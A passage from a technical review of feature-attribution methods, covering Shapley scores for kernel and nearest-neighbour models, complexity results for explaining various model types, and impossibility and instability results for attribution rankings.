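| Factor set to 1 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 |
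| Factor set to its average, 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04 |

On feature 2, the input is closer to the positive support vector than most people are. The interventional rule counts this in favour of the positive class, but PKeX-Shapley counts it against, because 0.8 is still less than a perfect match. The effect is reversed for negative support vectors, so in a machine with both kinds some of this cancels out, by an amount that depends on the data.

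Another experiment in the paper shows a similar effect. Mohammadi and colleagues apply the method to the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based measure of how much two samples differ. They generated two samples with 20 variables, ten with the same distribution in both samples and ten with different distributions. The ten identical variables got negative scores instead of zero, because even a variable unrelated to the difference multiplies the similarities by numbers below 1, which shrinks the total. They argue that negative scores are fitting, since these variables should not add to the difference. But a user who expects irrelevant variables to score zero could misread the scores as evidence that these variables make the samples more alike.

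Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well PKeX-Shapley finds relevant features in three simulations with 50 features, 17 of which affected the outcome. They trained an RBF machine and counted how many of the 17 were among each method's top 17. PKeX-Shapley roughly matched or beat four sampling-based methods, including RKHS-SHAP, in less than a tenth of the time. The test checks whether features are ranked correctly by the size of their scores, but not whether the scores have the right sign.

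PKeX-Shapley works with any kernel that is a product over features, including an RBF kernel with a separate γ for each feature. An analyst who has fitted these scales can therefore use the same kernel machine to get signed scores for individual predictions. PKeX-Shapley does not work with the full matrix M of a recursive feature machine, whose off-diagonal entries mix the features, or with the nearest-neighbour vote, which is not a sum of products. KNN-Shapley and its extension to weighted votes in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) score training examples rather than features.

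### Rewriting the model as a network

Bley and colleagues handle both model types by building a neural network that makes the same classifications as the original model, without any retraining. The network starts from comparisons between one positive example p and one negative example n:

z = (squared distance to n) − (squared distance to p)

This difference is linear in x because ‖x‖² cancels, so each comparison can be a linear unit with one weight per feature. In the two-example model, the difference is 5 − 4x₁ + 2x₂. The first layer has one such unit for every pair of opposite-class examples.

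Two further layers select the comparisons that decide the prediction. In a nearest-neighbour model with k = 3, a class wins if its second-nearest example is closer than the other class's second-nearest. Take the earlier case with positive examples at squared distances of 1, 2 and 10 and negative ones at 3, 4 and 5:

| Negative example at | Comparisons with the three positives | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
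| 3 | 2, 1, −7 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 2, −6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4, 3, −5 | 3 |

The second layer takes the second-largest value in each row, and the third layer takes the second-smallest of those values, which is 2. This is the difference between the two deciding distances, 4 and 2, and because it is positive, the network predicts the positive class, as the vote does.

For an RBF machine, each comparison also includes a constant that depends on the coefficients of the two support vectors. The other two layers use a smooth maximum and a smooth minimum, because every support vector has some influence. If the intercept is zero, the whole network simplifies to

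g(x) = (1/γ) × log(P/N)

where P is the total similarity of x to the positive support vectors, weighted by their coefficients, and N is the same total for the negative ones. The original machine computes P − N. Both are positive exactly when P is larger than N, so the decision boundary is the same. (If the intercept is not zero, its size goes into P or N, depending on its sign.)

Taking the ratio removes the peaks that made the original slopes misleading. For the two-example machine, g is 5 − 4x₁ + 2x₂, which is exactly the nearest-neighbour comparison. At (−1, 3), where the slopes of f had the wrong signs for moving away from the boundary, the slopes of g are still −4 and 2. Baehrens and colleagues' probability estimate uses a similar ratio but leaves out the fitted coefficients.

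However, f and g can rank inputs differently. At the point where f peaks, f is 1.16 and g is about 7.7. At (−1, 3), f is lower, at 0.55, but g is much higher, at 15. The scores therefore explain which side of the boundary an input is on, but not why f is larger for one person than for another.

### From the network back to the features

To get feature scores, Bley and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the layers. In an RBF machine, each support vector gets a weight equal to its share of P or N, so the closest ones usually count most. In a nearest-neighbour model, their recommended setting gives equal weight to the k nearest examples of each class. The score of feature s is then a weighted sum over pairs, in which each pair contributes

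2(pₛ − nₛ)(xₛ − ηmₛ)

where m is the midpoint between p and n, and η is a setting between 0 and 1 that moves the reference point from zero to the midpoint. With η = 1, the two-example model gives scores of 8 and −3 at (0, 0), the exact split of the margin. With η = 0, both scores are zero, because the method becomes gradient × input and the input is zero. Bley and colleagues recommend 0.8 for nearest neighbours, which gives 6.4 and −2.4. For RBF machines they recommend a value that rises with γ, from 0 for nearly linear machines to 1 for very curved ones.

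The sum over pairs splits into separate sums over positive and negative examples, so an explanation takes about as much computation as two predictions, even with thousands of support vectors.

The network reproduces the classifications exactly, but the scores may not add up to its output. With η = 1 and the recommended equal weights, they have the same form as Vascotto and colleagues' average-distance scores with squared distances, and the same problem. In the example with k = 3, they add up to −0.33, but the network's output is 2. Putting all the weight on the two deciding examples would give a total of 2, but the explanation would then depend entirely on those two. On simulated data, Bley and colleagues found that averaging over the largest possible group worked best.

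### Tests on eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues trained an RBF machine and a nearest-neighbour model on each of 11 datasets, and explained up to 300 predictions per model. To measure the quality of a feature ranking, they removed features from the highest-scoring to the lowest, replacing each with a random value that fitted the remaining features, and checked the predicted class after each step. A step counted as 1 if the class was unchanged and −1 if it had flipped, and they averaged these values over all steps. A lower average is better, because removing the most important features first should flip the prediction early.

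For the RBF machines, the network method ranked first on six datasets, second on two and third on three, out of six methods. For nearest neighbours, it beat both SHAP and occlusion on nine of the 11. Gradient methods were not an option there. The table compares it with SHAP on eight of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | RBF: network | RBF: SHAP | Neighbours: network | Neighbours: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
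| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 784 | 0.354 | 0.587 | 0.189 | 0.850 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 784 | 0.040 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.728 |
| Diabetes Risk | 16 | 0.234 | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.413 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 0.277 | 0.326 | 0.393 | 0.426 |
| Raisin | 7 | 0.611 | 0.601 | 0.623 | 0.632 |
| Rice | 7 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Real Estate Valuation | 6 | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.425 |
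| Car Evaluation | 6 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.111 | 0.067 |

The largest differences are on the images, especially with nearest neighbours. Changing one pixel out of 784 rarely changes which examples are nearest, so occlusion gives most pixels a score of zero. SHAP changes many pixels together, but Bley and colleagues gave it only 10 random feature orders. In each order, the vote probably changes at only a few of the 784 steps, and the pixels added at those steps receive the whole score. Ten orders are far too few to average this out, so the comparison does not show how well accurate Shapley values would do. It is still useful for someone with limited computing time, since even 10 orders take thousands of predictions per image and the network method takes the equivalent of two.

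SHAP had the best result for the RBF machine on Car Evaluation, Raisin and Real Estate Valuation, and for nearest neighbours on Car Evaluation and Rice. All of these datasets have six or seven features. The differences on Raisin and Real Estate Valuation are smaller than the reported standard deviations, but SHAP's lead on Car Evaluation is clearer. Six features form only 64 subsets, so an analyst could compute the Shapley values without sampling feature orders, and might get better results.

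The test also slightly favours the network method, because Bley and colleagues chose its recommended settings by their results on this same measure. They did so on separate simulated datasets, which limits the advantage. For the RBF machines, they also applied plain gradient × input to both the original function and the network. The results were better with the network on every dataset, so the gain does not come only from the choice of settings.

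Unlike a learned scale, these scores show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. An earlier study had used an RBF machine to rank the chemical properties that affect ratings of Portuguese white wine, without showing which ones raised the rating. Bley and colleagues trained two machines on the same data and plotted each property's score against its value. With γ = 0.2, moderate sugar raised the predicted rating, while low and high sugar lowered it. But in wines with a lot of chloride, sugar's score fell steadily as sugar increased. With γ = 0.0001, the machine is almost linear and the plots were essentially straight lines, so an analyst who had trained only that machine would have missed the benefit of moderate sugar.

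## For which models is explaining a prediction computationally hard?

The number of feature sets in the Shapley formula doubles with each extra feature and passes 10¹⁹ at 64 features. But for a linear model, the formula reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which can be computed without going through every set. Complexity theorists study which other models allow a similar shortcut.

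An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If that power is two, doubling the input multiplies the time by at most about four. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Checking a split is easy, but the number of possible splits doubles with each extra number.

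A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems, such as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard or #P-hard problem exactly on every input.

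### Trees that add and trees that vote

Marzouk and colleagues apply these classes to Shapley values. With a fixed reference point or the interventional rule, exact scores take polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. The problem is hard for tree ensembles that vote on a class and for several types of neural network, even with a single fixed reference. (They prove similar results for global scores, but define these as the average of the signed local scores, which is always zero for a linear model under the interventional rule.)

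If a forest averages its trees' outputs, an algorithm can score the features for each tree separately, as TreeSHAP does, and average the scores. In a majority vote, the forest outputs 1 if more than half of the trees do, and 0 otherwise. That output isn't a sum of one term per tree, because one tree's vote changes the output only if the others are nearly tied.

To prove that voting makes the problem NP-hard, Marzouk and colleagues use a well-known NP-hard problem called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions on yes/no variables, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of values meets them all. For a list of m conditions, they build this forest:

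1. For each condition, add a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and an extra feature e is 1.
2. Add m − 1 trees that always output 0.
3. Take a majority vote of all 2m − 1 trees.

A majority is m votes, so the forest outputs 1 only if e is 1 and every condition holds. Suppose we score e at an input of all ones, with all zeros as the reference. Each set of known features then gives one choice of values, with 1 for the known variables and 0 for the rest. Adding e to the set raises the output from 0 to 1 if that choice meets every condition, and otherwise leaves the output unchanged. The score of e is therefore positive exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

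If the forest averages the same trees, scoring e is easy. In the tree for "a or b or c", e adds 1 unless it becomes known before all three variables, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its score is ¾. Scoring e for the whole forest takes one such calculation per tree, and the result can't be used to tell whether any single choice meets all the conditions together. An analyst with a real random forest can usually avoid the hard problem in the same way, by explaining the share of votes instead of the winning class.

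A single unit in a neural network can compute the result of a weighted vote. Suppose three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 6 to pass. The third voter never affects the result. With many voters, deciding whether a particular one can ever affect the result is NP-hard. Marzouk and colleagues build networks that reproduce such votes, with each feature standing for a voter. A feature's Shapley value then reveals whether its voter can affect the result, so computing that value is at least as hard.

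### Logistic regression can be hard too

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that computing exact Shapley values for a predicted probability is #P-hard even for logistic regression. The result assumes independent features and holds even when all combinations of feature values are equally likely. If the analyst explains the log odds instead, the model is linear and the exact values are easy to compute.

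The proof relies on a general theorem that, when features are independent, scoring them is easy exactly when averaging the model's output is easy. By completeness, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who can compute the scores can also compute the average. Van den Broeck and colleagues show conversely that an algorithm can compute the scores from a modest number of average outputs, each calculated with slightly different feature probabilities.

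Averaging a logistic regression's output is hard because of its S-shaped curve. If the coefficients are large, the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 for almost every input, so the average is close to the share of inputs on the positive side of the boundary. Counting those inputs is closely related to counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is the problem the proof starts from.

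By the theorem, the RBF support vector machine is also an easy model, although Van den Broeck and colleagues do not list kernel machines among the easy ones. Its output f is a weighted sum of products, each with one factor per feature. When features are independent, the average of each product is the product of its factors' averages, which is quick to compute. Exact Shapley values of f therefore take polynomial time under the ordinary interventional rule for removing features, as well as under PKeX-Shapley's own rule.

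The conditional rule is much harder to compute when the features are dependent. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, with the training data as the distribution, computing it is #P-hard even for a model that outputs one feature and ignores the rest. Each set of known features picks out a different group of matching cases, and the Shapley formula uses the model's average output over each group. TreeSHAP can be fast because its path-dependent rule differs from the conditional rule. Unless P = NP, no change to TreeSHAP could make it compute exact conditional scores in polynomial time.

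### Narrow networks

Some restricted neural networks are easier to explain. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarized networks, in which all weights and unit outputs are 1 or −1. Computing SHAP values for these networks takes polynomial time if the width, the number of units per layer, is fixed, but remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed.

This is probably because each unit in the first layer only counts how many inputs match the signs of its weights. With 64 features and two units, there are at most 65² = 4,225 combinations of counts, so an algorithm can sort the roughly 10¹⁹ feature sets into a few thousand groups. With ten units, there could be more than 10¹⁸ combinations. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed width, but the exponent grows with the width, so this grouping helps only with very narrow networks.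 According to the paper, computation becomes more manageable if each unit also needs only a few matches to switch on.

### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals for nearest neighbours

Barceló and colleagues study sufficient reasons and counterfactuals for nearest-neighbour models, rather than feature scores. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different prediction, and the aim is usually to find the one nearest to the original input.

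In the two-example model with k = 1, neither feature alone is a sufficient reason for the positive prediction at (0, 0), because a large enough change in the other reverses it. But if the features could never be negative, fixing feature 1 at 0 would be enough to guarantee the prediction. The nearest counterfactual lies just beyond (1, −0.5), about 1.12 away.

The difficulty depends on how the model measures distance. City-block distance adds up the absolute differences between features, and Hamming distance counts how many yes/no features differ. Barceló and colleagues consider odd values of k:

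| Task | Euclidean (straight-line) | City-block or Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest counterfactual | Polynomial for fixed k | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient reason with no spare feature | Polynomial for fixed k | Polynomial for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is not necessarily the smallest. Suppose a model with three yes/no features predicts positive only if feature 3 is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. At (0, 0, 0), feature 3 alone guarantees the negative prediction. Features 1 and 2 together also guarantee it, but neither is enough without the other. An algorithm that drops features one at a time could stop at either set.

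Counterfactuals are easier to compute under Euclidean distance because a linear function of the input determines which of two stored examples is closer. The inputs that get a particular prediction therefore form a collection of flat-sided regions, one for each choice of the examples that decide the vote, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each. However, the number of regions to check grows quickly with k. For 550 people, half in each class, it is 275 when k = 1 and about 3 × 10¹⁸ when k = 9. Barceló and colleagues show that this task is unlikely to have an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial with a power that does not grow with k.

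Under city-block distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard even with one stored example per class. Changing a feature doesn't affect the difference between the input's distances to the two examples until the feature reaches the nearer example's value, and it has no further effect once the feature passes the other's. Finding the smallest change that alters the prediction therefore involves choosing which features to move all the way to the farther value. This resembles the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items that each have a weight and a value, and the proof starts from a version of that problem.

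The handwritten 4 that is classified as a 9 after 13 pixel changes is an example of the NP-hard counterfactual problem, because the images are black and white and distance is measured by the number of pixels that differ (Hamming distance). No smaller number of changes would have altered the prediction.

Barceló and colleagues found such explanations with solvers, which are programs designed to search efficiently for solutions to hard problems. They report times under two minutes on a 2020 laptop for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, although when discussing the experiments they claim only up to a thousand examples. All the experiments used k = 1, so they do not show how long explaining a prediction would take with k = 9.

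Neither Barceló and colleagues nor *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* covers Shapley feature scores for nearest neighbours, but the argument about weighted votes also applies to them. With k = 1 and two stored examples, the predicted class depends on whether a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold, and suitable positions for the examples can produce any weights and threshold. Exact Shapley values for the predicted class are therefore hard to compute in general, even with a fixed reference. They are also hard to compute for the predicted class of an RBF machine, because an RBF machine trained on those two examples has the same boundary.

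### When an additive form helps

An additive model has one term, or curve, per feature. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find that the difficulty of explaining such a model depends on its output, the type of curve and the possible values of the features. They assume that the features are independent. When the model predicts a number, Shapley values take polynomial time if the curves are splines, which consist of short polynomial pieces. They also take polynomial time for any type of curve if each feature has only a few possible values.

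The problem becomes #P-hard if the curves are neural networks or boosted trees and the features can take very many values. A single number with 30 binary digits can encode 30 yes/no answers, so a network with one such input can be as complicated as a network with 30 yes/no inputs. This result applies to averages over a feature's whole range. In practice, analysts commonly average each curve over a dataset instead, which takes only one evaluation per case and feature.

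When an additive model predicts a class, Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for every type of curve, because applying a threshold to the total turns the model into a weighted vote. Bassan and colleagues show that coarser coefficients can help if each feature has few possible values. For example, a model with 64 yes/no features and whole-number coefficients between −10 and 10 can produce at most 1,281 different totals. An algorithm can go through the features one by one and count how many sets of features lead to each total, instead of examining every set. Rounding a model's coefficients before deploying it could therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for exact Shapley values.

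An additive form also makes it easier to find the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose the total is 4, the model predicts positive for any total of at least 0, and changes to features 1 to 4 could lower the total by at most 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Fixing feature 1 is enough, because the others can lower the total only to 0.5. An algorithm that tries to free the features in order would free features 1 and 3 but leave 2 and 4 fixed, and it could then free neither of those two.

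Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this idea for additive models whose curves are small neural networks. They consider only changes within a certain distance of the input. Their method has two stages:

1. For each feature, a verifier (a program that proves statements about a network's outputs) bounds how far changing that feature could push the total towards the other class. The method ranks the features by these effects.
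2. A binary search finds how many of the top features it must fix to guarantee the prediction.

With 30 features, the second stage needs about five checks of the whole model, whereas an exhaustive search could need a billion. Bassan and colleagues compared the method with one that frees features one at a time, starting with those to which the model is least sensitive. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time:

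| Dataset | Ranking and binary search | One feature at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 seconds | 16.3 features, 637 seconds |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 seconds | 3.8 features, 408 seconds |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 seconds | 9.5 features, 250 seconds |

The new method was slower on the home-equity data, but it guarantees the smallest possible set. Five minutes per explanation on that data is still long for a model whose curves an analyst could plot instead.

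### Hard in the worst case

These results support the usual view that linear regression and single trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but a model's type alone does not determine how hard it is to explain. Logistic regression is easy to explain on the log-odds scale but hard on the probability scale. A forest is easy to explain if it averages its trees' outputs but hard if the trees vote. The RBF machine has no coefficient per feature, yet exact scores for its output f are easy to compute when features are independent.

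Hardness also refers to exact answers in the worst case, which may not matter to a user. Suppose a 3-SAT problem has 30 variables and exactly one solution, which sets 15 of them to 1. In the voting forest, the score of e is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An exact algorithm has to distinguish this score from zero, but an analyst could safely treat it as zero.

Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP has no formal guarantee of accuracy, and they leave open how well algorithms can approximate the hard cases. A simpler method, which averages each feature's contribution over random orders of the features, does have a guarantee. If the output lies between 0 and 1, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error after M orders is at most 1/√M, however many features there are. With 10,000 orders it is at most 0.01. For 64 features and a fixed reference, this takes about 630,000 predictions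 per explained case, which is a lot but far fewer than 10¹⁹. The result is accurate enough to find the features with large scores, though perhaps not to rank many small ones.

Sampling works much less well for finding sufficient reasons, because a single missed input can break the guarantee. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced values, explanations took five to seven seconds instead of minutes. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient on the Credit data and 25% on the home-equity data.

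## What can feature scores fail to tell, even when computed exactly?

With enough computing time, an analyst could calculate exact Shapley values even for nearest-neighbour models, kernel machines and neural networks. Some of the credit might still go to features that only cancel noise, and another method might give different scores. Even for one method and a known model, exact scores leave some common questions open, such as what the model does when one feature changes and the others stay the same. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark.

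Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is both linear and, in the usual sense, complete. They call a method linear if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the score that the feature's term would get as a model by itself.

### One score, three kinds of behaviour

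Suppose a model has one feature, the reference point is 0 and the input is 2. Completeness then fixes the score at f(2) − f(0), whatever the function does elsewhere. All three of these functions give a score of 1:

| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Score | f(2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Falling: x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flat: x up to 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

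Increasing the feature from 2 to 2.5 raises the output of one function, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged.

Functions that behave identically near the input can also have different scores. If we keep x/2 above 1.5 but replace it below 1.5 with a straight line that starts at 5, the score becomes 1 − 5 = −4, although the function has not changed near 2.

The general proof works the same way. It starts from any behaviour near the input, attaches a straight line outside that neighbourhood, and tilts the line until the average output over the reference cases produces the desired score. This requires some reference cases outside the neighbourhood, which is almost always true in practice. With several features, the constructed models are additive, so linearity reduces each feature to the one-feature case. (SHAP here means the interventional rule. Bilodeau and colleagues expect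 a similar result for the conditional rule but do not prove it.)

### No better than guessing

A feature's score can fail to show whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. A rising model and a falling model can have the same score, so any rule that guesses the direction from the score must treat them alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule's lowest chance of being right on any rising model and its lowest chance on any falling model cannot add up to more than 1. A coin toss reaches that limit with ½ and ½, and always answering "rising" reaches it with 1 and 0.

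The same argument applies to whether the output reacts to a feature at all, but not to how much the feature contributed to the difference from the reference, which the score was designed to measure. In the table, 1 is the correct contribution for all three functions. For very small changes, the plain gradient is by definition the answer to the user's question.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often the scores mislead on models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also work out an average case with functions such as f = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference cases have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The slope at the input is then 2a − 1 and the score is 0.4a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

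They then trained neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections. For each test case, they raised and lowered one feature by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether its score predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

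The direction test was needlessly hard on SHAP, though, because it treated a high score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. That inference fails even for a linear model, where the score w(x − μ) is negative for a positive coefficient whenever the feature is below its mean. The score's sign therefore matches the coefficient's only about half the time. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, since a feature is never below its minimum.

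Dividing a linear model's score by x − μ gives the coefficient exactly, unless x equals μ. The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere, so the difference in output between two points determines it.

### Do kernel machines and trees escape too?

The theorem applies when the class of possible models includes every function that combines the chosen local behaviour with linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition.

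RBF machines cannot reproduce the functions in the table exactly. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) proves that every function in the RBF kernel's space is real analytic, which means that its behaviour on any short stretch determines the rest of it, so it cannot be straight for a while and then bend. But the RBF kernel can approximate continuous functions, a property that *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) calls "universal", so some RBF machines are very close to the table's rising and falling functions. Their scores may be slightly different from 1, but multiplying one machine's coefficients by a number close to 1 makes the scores equal without changing the direction of its slope. The conclusion about direction therefore holds for RBF machines too, as long as nothing limits the size of the coefficients. Training usually does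 limit them, and a machine with a very small γ is nearly linear, so the problem may be milder in practice.

Trees have steps instead of slopes, so they don't meet the condition either, but a tree needs only three leaves to have the same problem. Suppose a tree outputs 0 below 1, 1 between 1 and 2.2, and either 2 or 0 above 2.2. The score at 2 is the same in both cases, but raising the feature to 2.5 increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second. The same can happen in a nearest-neighbour model with k = 1. Suppose it has stored a negative example at 0, a positive one at 2 and another example at 3. The label of the example at 3 doesn't affect the score at 2, but it determines whether raising the feature past 2.5 changes the prediction.

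Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether an explanation narrows down which model produced it. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it are less able, as a class, to fit random labels than the original class of models. By this definition, exact SHAP scores are informative for trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The scores at x depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can put points that share no feature value with x in separate, tiny leaves and give them any outputs without changing the scores.

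The same result applies to additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though SHAP then gives each curve's exact contribution. Gradients are informative for linear models and for functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly. However, this definition of "informative" is weak. The scores for the three-leaf trees above count as informative because the trees are shallow, but those scores cannot show which way the output will move.

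### Asking the model directly

An analyst who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues found the correct answers for their experiments this way, using 20 altered copies of each case per feature. For the tabular datasets, most of which had about ten features, this takes about 200 predictions per case. Their SHAP scores used 500 sets of features and 100 background cases, which takes up to 50,000 predictions per case, and usually gave a worse answer.

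The question must specify which feature changes and by how much. It also helps to know how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and a user asks whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Test points 0.01 apart are close enough to detect such a change, so five predictions are enough. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if ten features can change at once, it takes roughly 20,000 random tests to have an over 90% chance of detecting the change.

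Trees and nearest-neighbour votes have no limit on their slopes, so a narrow step could lie between two test points. But we can read a tree's thresholds directly, and we can calculate a nearest-neighbour model's switching points from its stored examples, as with the switch at 1.25 in the earlier two-example model.

### Scores for groups of features

Testing several features together exposes another limit of single-feature scores. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how well a list of scores predicts the output when only some features are present and the rest are set to zero. Consider f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). With zeros as the reference, the Shapley values are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Alternatively, we could give a score of 1 to the group {1, 2} and a score of 1 to the group {2, 3}, and count a group only when all its features are present:

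| Features present | Output | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of group scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The errors of the Shapley values add up to 4, and the group scores have no error. Other single-feature scores can have a smaller total error than the Shapley values, but never below 2.

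The paper proves a lower bound of this kind for larger functions with the same pattern, and finds that the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. It also proves that m groups are enough for a perfect result on any polynomial with m terms. The difficulty in these functions comes from interactions between the features. The paper calls the features correlated, but its proof does not use their distribution.

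The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of feature sets, so the average error can still be small. With 30 features, scoring every feature zero gives a total error of 2,048 over about a billion sets. The average is tiny because almost all of those sets have an output of zero, even though the scores explain nothing. A better reason to prefer groups is that they can show that features 1 and 2 work only as a pair, which no list of single-feature scores can show.

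Finding the right groups is hard because there are so many possible ones. The Sum-of-Parts method trains an extra network that chooses up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing model makes a prediction from each group alone, and the final prediction is a weighted sum of these. The weights therefore describe the final prediction exactly, but that prediction may differ from the existing model's prediction for the whole input. A group covering a fifth of a photograph can also contain a lot, and the method does not divide the group's score among its features.

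### When retraining changes the ranking

Retraining causes a different problem, which also affects models that people usually consider easy to explain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider global rankings of features and define three requirements:

- **Faithful:** the ranking follows the order of the model's own scores.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
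- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

Suppose one training run scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A ranking that stays the same across runs must then either contradict one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The proof takes only a few lines, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. It is harder to determine how often training runs disagree in this way.

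Models disagree about which of two features matters more when the features carry nearly the same information and are about equally useful. In data on breast tumours, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 boosted-tree models, their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none of the pairs had an unstable order. Collinearity alone is therefore not enough to make the order unstable, although the paper's subtitle attributes the impossibility to it.

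The effect also depends on the type of model:

- **Boosted trees:** each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so the feature that gets used first absorbs the signal that the two features share. Caraker and colleagues derive that it should score 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratios of split counts at that correlation were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.
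- **Lasso:** they give an infinite ratio at any correlation, on the grounds that the lasso keeps one feature from each group and drops the rest. This is too strong. If y = x₁ + x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5, a lasso with a small penalty and plenty of data keeps both, with nearly equal coefficients. The claim is closer to the truth for near-duplicates.
- **Random forests:** the trees train independently, so credit evens out and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. Chance can still decide which of two equally useful features comes first, but their scores will be close.

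Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the tumour data. Across 20 networks, 87% of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Random sampling in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since recomputing the scores of a single network made only 11% of pairs flip that often.

### How common is it?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, and ranked the features in each model by average absolute SHAP score. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the majority. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

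A dataset needs only one unstable pair of features to be counted, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The unstable pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But the count may also include pairs that are mostly stable. A pair that flips in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, and a dataset may contain dozens of such pairs. The survey still shows that the top of a SHAP ranking can depend on the random seed in many ordinary datasets, at least for boosted trees.

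The choice of model can change the explanation a person receives. Caraker and colleagues compared 25 models in a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection depended on the model, though each explanation may have been correct for its own model.

### Averaging over models

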